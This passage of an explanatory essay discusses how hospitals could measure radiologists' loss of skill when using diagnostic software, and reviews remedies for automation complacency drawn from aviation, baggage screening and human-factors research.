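Before the software arrives, every radiologist reads 100 old scans without it. The evaluators choose scans of patients whose later tests showed whether they had a tumour. They then randomly choose half of the hospitals to get the software first. The other hospitals serve as a comparison group, which the Polish colonoscopy study lacked. Randomizing whole hospitals is better than randomizing individual radiologists because colleagues in one department share cases and pick up each other's habits.

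If changes in radiologists' scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the evaluators need about 40 radiologists in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. They need about 58 if each hospital contributes ten radiologists and colleagues' scores tend to change together, with a correlation of 0.05. If a fifth of the radiologists then leave before the end, each group has to start with about 73.

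People who leave before the last test can also distort the result. Suppose 40 radiologists use the software, and 30 of them lose 2 points while the other 10 lose 14. The average loss is 5 points. If five of those 10 leave before the last test, the average loss among the remaining 35 is 3.7 points. Testing people as they leave would reduce this problem.

The comparison group raises an ethical problem, since its patients wait two years for software that may help them. If early results show a clear benefit, the hospitals may have to end the wait, which would also end the comparison.

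### How long the study should last

Mbelekani and Bengler set no minimum length for a long-term study. They cite Martens and Jenssen's 2012 proposal that drivers adapt to assistance systems in five phases.

| Phase | Duration |
|---|---|
| First encounter | 1–6 hours |
| Learning | 3–4 weeks |
| Trust | 1–6 months |
| Adjustment | 6–12 months |
| Readjustment | 1–2 years |

Several studies of how drivers learn to use adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, lasted between two weeks and two months. On this timetable, they would have ended before drivers had finished adjusting. Patten, whom Mbelekani and Bengler also cite, counts a study as long-term only if it lasts more than about six months.

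Novelty is another reason to avoid short studies. People often perform better with a technology while it is new. One estimate, from research on educational technology, is that this effect takes at least two months to become minimal, though that may not hold for radiologists. Mbelekani and Bengler advise researchers to consider whether novelty explains their results in any study of up to three months. They add that curiosity about a system may also come later, after someone has owned it for a while.

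Calendar time can be misleading too. Metz and colleagues objected that phases like these partly reflect how long people had the car, not how long they used the automation. Mbelekani and Bengler therefore recommend recording how far and how intensively people drive with the system as well as how long they have owned it. In the hospitals, a full-time radiologist might read 10,000 scans a year with the software and a part-time colleague 1,000, so the evaluators should count the scans each person reads with and without the software.

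Two years would cover all five phases, though nobody has shown that radiologists follow the same timetable as drivers. Mbelekani and Bengler also point out that long use does not necessarily produce long-term effects; some effects disappear, and some of those come back.

### Repeated tests without the aid

The evaluators repeat the unaided test after the first day with the software, and again after 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. The first-day test helps distinguish an immediate loss from a later one. Retesting some radiologists after a week's leave would help distinguish lost skill from a brief drop in effort.

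Each test also gives the radiologists practice. They may remember particular scans, so they need a new set of similar difficulty each time. The comparison group takes the same tests, so the evaluators can subtract improvement that comes from practice. But this subtraction will not reveal whether the tests help people keep a skill they would otherwise lose. The evaluators can check for that by testing some radiologists only at the beginning and end. If those tested six times lose nothing and those tested twice lose 8 points, the tests have prevented the loss, and untested staff will probably lose skill as well.

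Airlines have a similar difficulty in testing pilots. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, warns that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. It recommends including unexpected tasks, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic thrust or help from air traffic control. The radiologists' tests should likewise include some unusual diseases.

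The vendor may update the software during the two years. Keeping the old version would make the results easier to interpret, but it could leave patients exposed to a fault that the vendor has already fixed. If the hospitals accept updates, the evaluators should record which version each radiologist used for each scan and test them without the software shortly before and after a major change. If results with the software jump but unaided scores stay the same, the gain came from the software rather than from the radiologists' own skill. Users may also have to relearn parts of an updated system, which could temporarily lower their results.

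Testing radiologists on old scans doesn't put patients at risk, because nobody's treatment depends on the test. But radiologists know this and may take more or less care than usual. Physicians are harder to test safely on colonoscopies, because they have to examine real patients. If the aid helps, some patients will lose that help during the test unless a second examiner checks the result.

### Planted failures

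Because the software rarely fails, waiting for enough natural failures could take longer than a radiologist's career. Evaluators can instead take old scans with known software errors and add them to a radiologist's normal list. As soon as the radiologist decides on a case, the system reveals that it was a test and keeps the report out of any patient's record. Test cases should stay off urgent lists, where they could delay someone's treatment.

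A planted failure can change the behaviour it measures. In the second AutoCAMS experiment, people who had already encountered one failure were much less likely to accept the next. The response to the first planted failure is therefore the best guide to what untested colleagues would do. The evaluators could test whether longer use makes radiologists more careless by randomly assigning each one to encounter the first planted failure after either one month or 24 months.

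This gives only one clean result per person. Later planted failures would add data, but by then the radiologists would have learned to expect them. Detecting a rise in missed failures from 20% to 40% would take about 82 radiologists in each of the two timing groups, but under the plan only about 73 in total would have the software. The evaluators would have to recruit more hospitals or accept a less certain answer.

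Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing how often a computer fails, because "the operator will then not trust the system." Suppose the software makes one mistake in 1,000 scans and the evaluators add ten more. The radiologists then see 11 times as many failures and may check far more than the software's real record justifies. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer aid because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

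One or two planted failures per person a year would do less damage, especially if the system identifies each one afterwards. The hospitals should also tell staff in advance that test cases may appear. This is fairer, but it may make staff more alert than usual.

### Busy sessions

To test for complacency under a heavy workload, the evaluators have each radiologist read old scans in two one-hour sessions, with the same number of software failures in each. In one session, scans arrive at an easy pace. In the other, they arrive faster, and actors playing emergency physicians call with questions.

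If radiologists catch 90% of the failures in the quiet session but 50% in the busy one, the quiet result is a poor guide to how they would perform on a busy night shift. Repeating both sessions after two years would show whether the effect of workload had grown. The evaluators should also ask the radiologists what they saw on some of the scans, since the AutoCAMS students could open the right readings without absorbing the information.

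The busy session can also reveal clumsy automation. The evaluators record when radiologists dismiss false marks, change settings or work out why the software marked something, and how long this takes. They compare the total with the time the software saves over the same period. To separate awkward design from unfamiliarity, they need to repeat the comparison once the radiologists know the system well.

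Deliberately overloading radiologists while they are treating real patients would be unsafe, so these sessions have to be simulations. They take staff away from other work, and an actor on the telephone may not create the same pressure as a patient who is getting worse.

### New staff

Veterans built skills before the software arrived, so evaluators need to report newcomers' results separately. Averaging everyone together would mostly hide weak learning among a few recent recruits. Evaluators should compare newcomers who have the software with newcomers at the same stage who do not, because a radiologist in her first year will naturally do worse than someone with 20 years' experience.

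With about seven hospitals in each group, each hiring one radiologist a year, recruiting 40 newcomers per group would take nearly six years. By then the comparison hospitals would have had the software for almost four years. To keep a comparison, the hospitals could randomly assign some newcomers to spend part of their training reading scans without the software. These trainees would work more slowly, and a senior colleague would have to check their reports.

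### Preparing people for failures

Some remedies try to make people better at noticing failures, and others try to preserve their ability to work without automation. Of the first kind, letting trainees experience failures has the best experimental support, mainly from the second AutoCAMS experiment. Trainers could do this cheaply by showing radiologists scans on which the software had gone wrong. But the experiment covered only a few hours, so hospitals would need to find out how often to repeat the training.

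In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Experiencing failures could still help, because training may make the bias less common without eliminating it.

Ordinary extra practice has worked less well. Indramani Singh, a psychologist at Banaras Hindu University in India, and others found in 2001 that it did not reduce complacency. In *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, Singh, Singh and Saha (2007) gave 80 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training with automation. The participants then spent an hour on the same kinds of task as in the three-task flight simulation: tracking, fuel management and gauges, with the gauges automated.

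The group with longer training detected 50.8% of the automation's failures and the group with shorter training detected 49.1%, a difference that was not significant. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published statistics, runs from 8 percentage points worse with longer training to 11 points better, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The longer training did improve reaction times and fuel management. Singh and colleagues had told participants to pay attention only to tracking and fuel, even though participants also had to catch the automation's failures. These instructions may have limited what any training could achieve.

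Training people to divide their attention addresses the cause more directly. In variable-priority training, people practise several tasks together while the instructor keeps changing which one matters most. They learn how much worse they do on one task when they concentrate on another. This training fits the finding that complacency arises when tasks compete, but few researchers have tested it as a remedy, and a benefit in training might not carry over to a real night shift.

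### False threats in baggage screening

Airports routinely use planted cases. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener that the weapon was artificial, whether or not the screener spotted it. This gives screeners more practice at finding weapons and gives managers a record of how many the screeners miss.

Laboratory work on rare targets gives the practice some support. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Showing targets more often might therefore keep screeners alert. This evidence is indirect because real weapons are too rare for an airport to measure easily whether screeners find more of them. Screeners might also learn to recognise the artificial pictures.

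Bainbridge's warning about trust applies less to these false weapons than to planted failures of a diagnostic aid, because false weapons make threats seem more common without making a machine look unreliable. In the hospital, the evaluators could similarly add old scans with tumours that the software had marked correctly. Radiologists would then see tumours more often without seeing more software errors. This might keep them searching, but it would not test whether they catch the software's mistakes.

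### Returning some of the work to people

Another approach is to return the automated task to the operator for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested this with the three-task flight simulation over three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group monitored the engine gauges by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had monitored the automation poorly did so. The gauges stayed automated for everyone else.

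All the groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that took the task back for ten minutes of manual work detected significantly more failures afterwards than before. This is encouraging because the interruption was short and people still had other tasks to do while monitoring. But the experiment ended 40 minutes later, so it cannot show whether the benefit would last for a whole shift or whether people would get used to regular interruptions.

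Returning a task to someone because they are doing badly could also be dangerous. A radiologist may be missing the software's errors because too many urgent scans have arrived, and taking the software away would add work when there is least time for it. A fixed period of manual work at a quiet time is safer, though it will not always come when attention is weakest.

To preserve skill, Bainbridge similarly proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. In a hospital, radiologists could read the first few scans of the day before the software's marks appear, then use the marks to correct anything they had missed. Patients would still benefit from the software, and the radiologists would learn each day how well they read scans without it. The main drawback would be that these scans take longer to read.

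If manual control during a shift is impractical, Bainbridge thought that operators must practise on a simulator suited to the skill. A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and simple pictures can teach operators to recognise some faults from steady readings on a control panel. Faults that show only as changes over time require a simulator that reproduces those changes, and fast, accurate reactions require one that closely matches the real plant. Frequent practice on a closely matched simulator can let operators respond almost automatically to a sudden fault, which gives them time to think.

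A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has anticipated. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies, using events known to the trainer but not the trainee. She considered it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for their intelligence, since written procedures cannot cover every possibility. She also thought practice was the wrong remedy for processes that can fail within seconds and without warning. These need a reliable automatic response, and if designers cannot build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

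### What aviation regulators advise

The US Federal Aviation Administration's safety alert *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encourages airlines to let pilots practise flying by hand on ordinary flights when conditions permit, as well as in simulators. It suggests that pilots periodically fly the whole departure and arrival this way, and potentially the entire flight. The captain should decide when this is appropriate, considering factors such as weather, traffic and the crew's experience.

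The FAA repeated this advice in 2022 and added that policies requiring too much automation may weaken manual skills. It also asked airlines to give practice to the extra pilots on long flights, who may spend little time at the controls. The FAA lists this guidance as active, but it has no legal force. Separate regulations require airlines to train pilots in certain manual manoeuvres, such as flying with unreliable airspeed readings.

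European officials are more cautious. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, encourages manual flying in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights. But it notes that the FAA's guidance allows extensive manual flying in normal operations, and it calls for a careful assessment of when pilots should practise with passengers aboard. The bulletin is not mandatory either. European airlines' policies range from full automation except for take-off and landing to switching it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

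*Manual Flight Operations* (2024), from RASG-PA, a safety group for the Americas, encourages manual flying through airline policies and simulator sessions. AVweb's *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* reports that a US safety committee advised private pilots to hand-fly regularly and know how to disconnect the automation quickly. The committee warned that an autopilot can hold its heading or altitude while ice builds up or the fuel becomes unbalanced.

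None of these bodies says how much manual flying is enough. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. EASA asks airlines to monitor flight data for changes in how often and how far pilots stray from normal precision, and to adjust their policies accordingly. Such monitoring could reveal both the risks of manual practice and a decline in handling, but it would be less useful for checking whether pilots can diagnose a fault or keep track of their position. The FAA reports a pattern in accidents and incidents of manual flying errors linked to weak cognitive skills when something unusual happens. Pilots who practise only on clear days with the flight director on may be preserving the skills that are least likely to decline.

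The evidence for the advice is also weaker than it can sound. The Boeing 747 simulator study tested its pilots only once, so it did not measure any decline. Yet ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, cited the study as concluding that cognitive skills erode quickly without practice.

### Which skills are worth keeping

All these remedies take time that trainees could use to learn better techniques, and some lost skills may not matter. Surgeons once treated many stomach ulcers by cutting the nerve that stimulates acid or by removing part of the stomach. Drugs that reduce acid, and antibiotics against the bacterium that causes many ulcers, have made these planned operations rare. Most surgeons no longer need practice at them, and patients are better off.

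People still need the older skill when they have to supervise the new technology or take over from it. Surgeons now remove most gallbladders through small cuts, using a camera, but they may have to open the abdomen during the operation if heavy bleeding starts or they cannot see the anatomy clearly. Open surgery is therefore still part of the newer method, even if surgeons rarely need it.

An organisation can decide whether to keep a skill by asking four questions.

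1. Would anyone use the skill to catch the aid's errors, or to work when the aid is unavailable?
2. How quickly would they need it, and could they wait, stop safely or call someone else?
3. How much harm would follow if they did the task badly?
4. How much would regular practice cost, including any harm from the practice itself?

Suppose a radiology department reads 200 scans a day and loses its software for two days a year. On those days, radiologists who have kept their skill misread 10% of scans, while those who have lost it misread 25%. Keeping the skill therefore prevents 60 errors a year. If ten radiologists each practise for an hour a week, 50 weeks a year, the department spends 500 hours, or about eight hours for each error prevented. But if 90% of the scans can wait until the software returns, practice prevents only six errors a year, and each takes about 83 hours of practice to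 prevent.

A department that counts only breakdowns could greatly underestimate the value of radiologists' skill, because they also use it to catch errors when supervising the software. If the department reads 50,000 scans a year and the software gets 1% of them wrong, there are 500 errors to catch. If practised radiologists catch 80% of these and unpractised ones 40%, practice prevents another 200 errors a year.

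The answers to these questions differ for two skills in the Boeing 747 study. When all the airspeed readings are wrong, pilots have to recognise the problem and control the aircraft immediately, so every pilot needs that skill. When the flight computer fails, a controller with radar can often give the crew headings to follow. There is therefore less reason to practise navigating by radio beacon frequently, though crews who fly where radar coverage is poor still have reason to do so.

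If there is time to call for help, a few specialists may be enough. They need regular practice and some overlap in what they know. When one person left the accounting firm, it lost much of its remaining expertise.

How much manual skill a supervisor needs is often uncertain. A radiologist might recognise that the software is wrong without being able to find tumours quickly unaided. To check, the hospitals could compare each radiologist's unaided score with the share of planted failures they catch. If low scorers catch as many as high scorers, the department has less reason to preserve unaided reading for the sake of supervision. If high scorers catch more, that would be weaker evidence for practice, because careful people may do well on both. To find out whether practice itself helps, the hospitals would have to randomly assign extra unaided reading to some radiologists and see whether they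 catch more of the software's mistakes.
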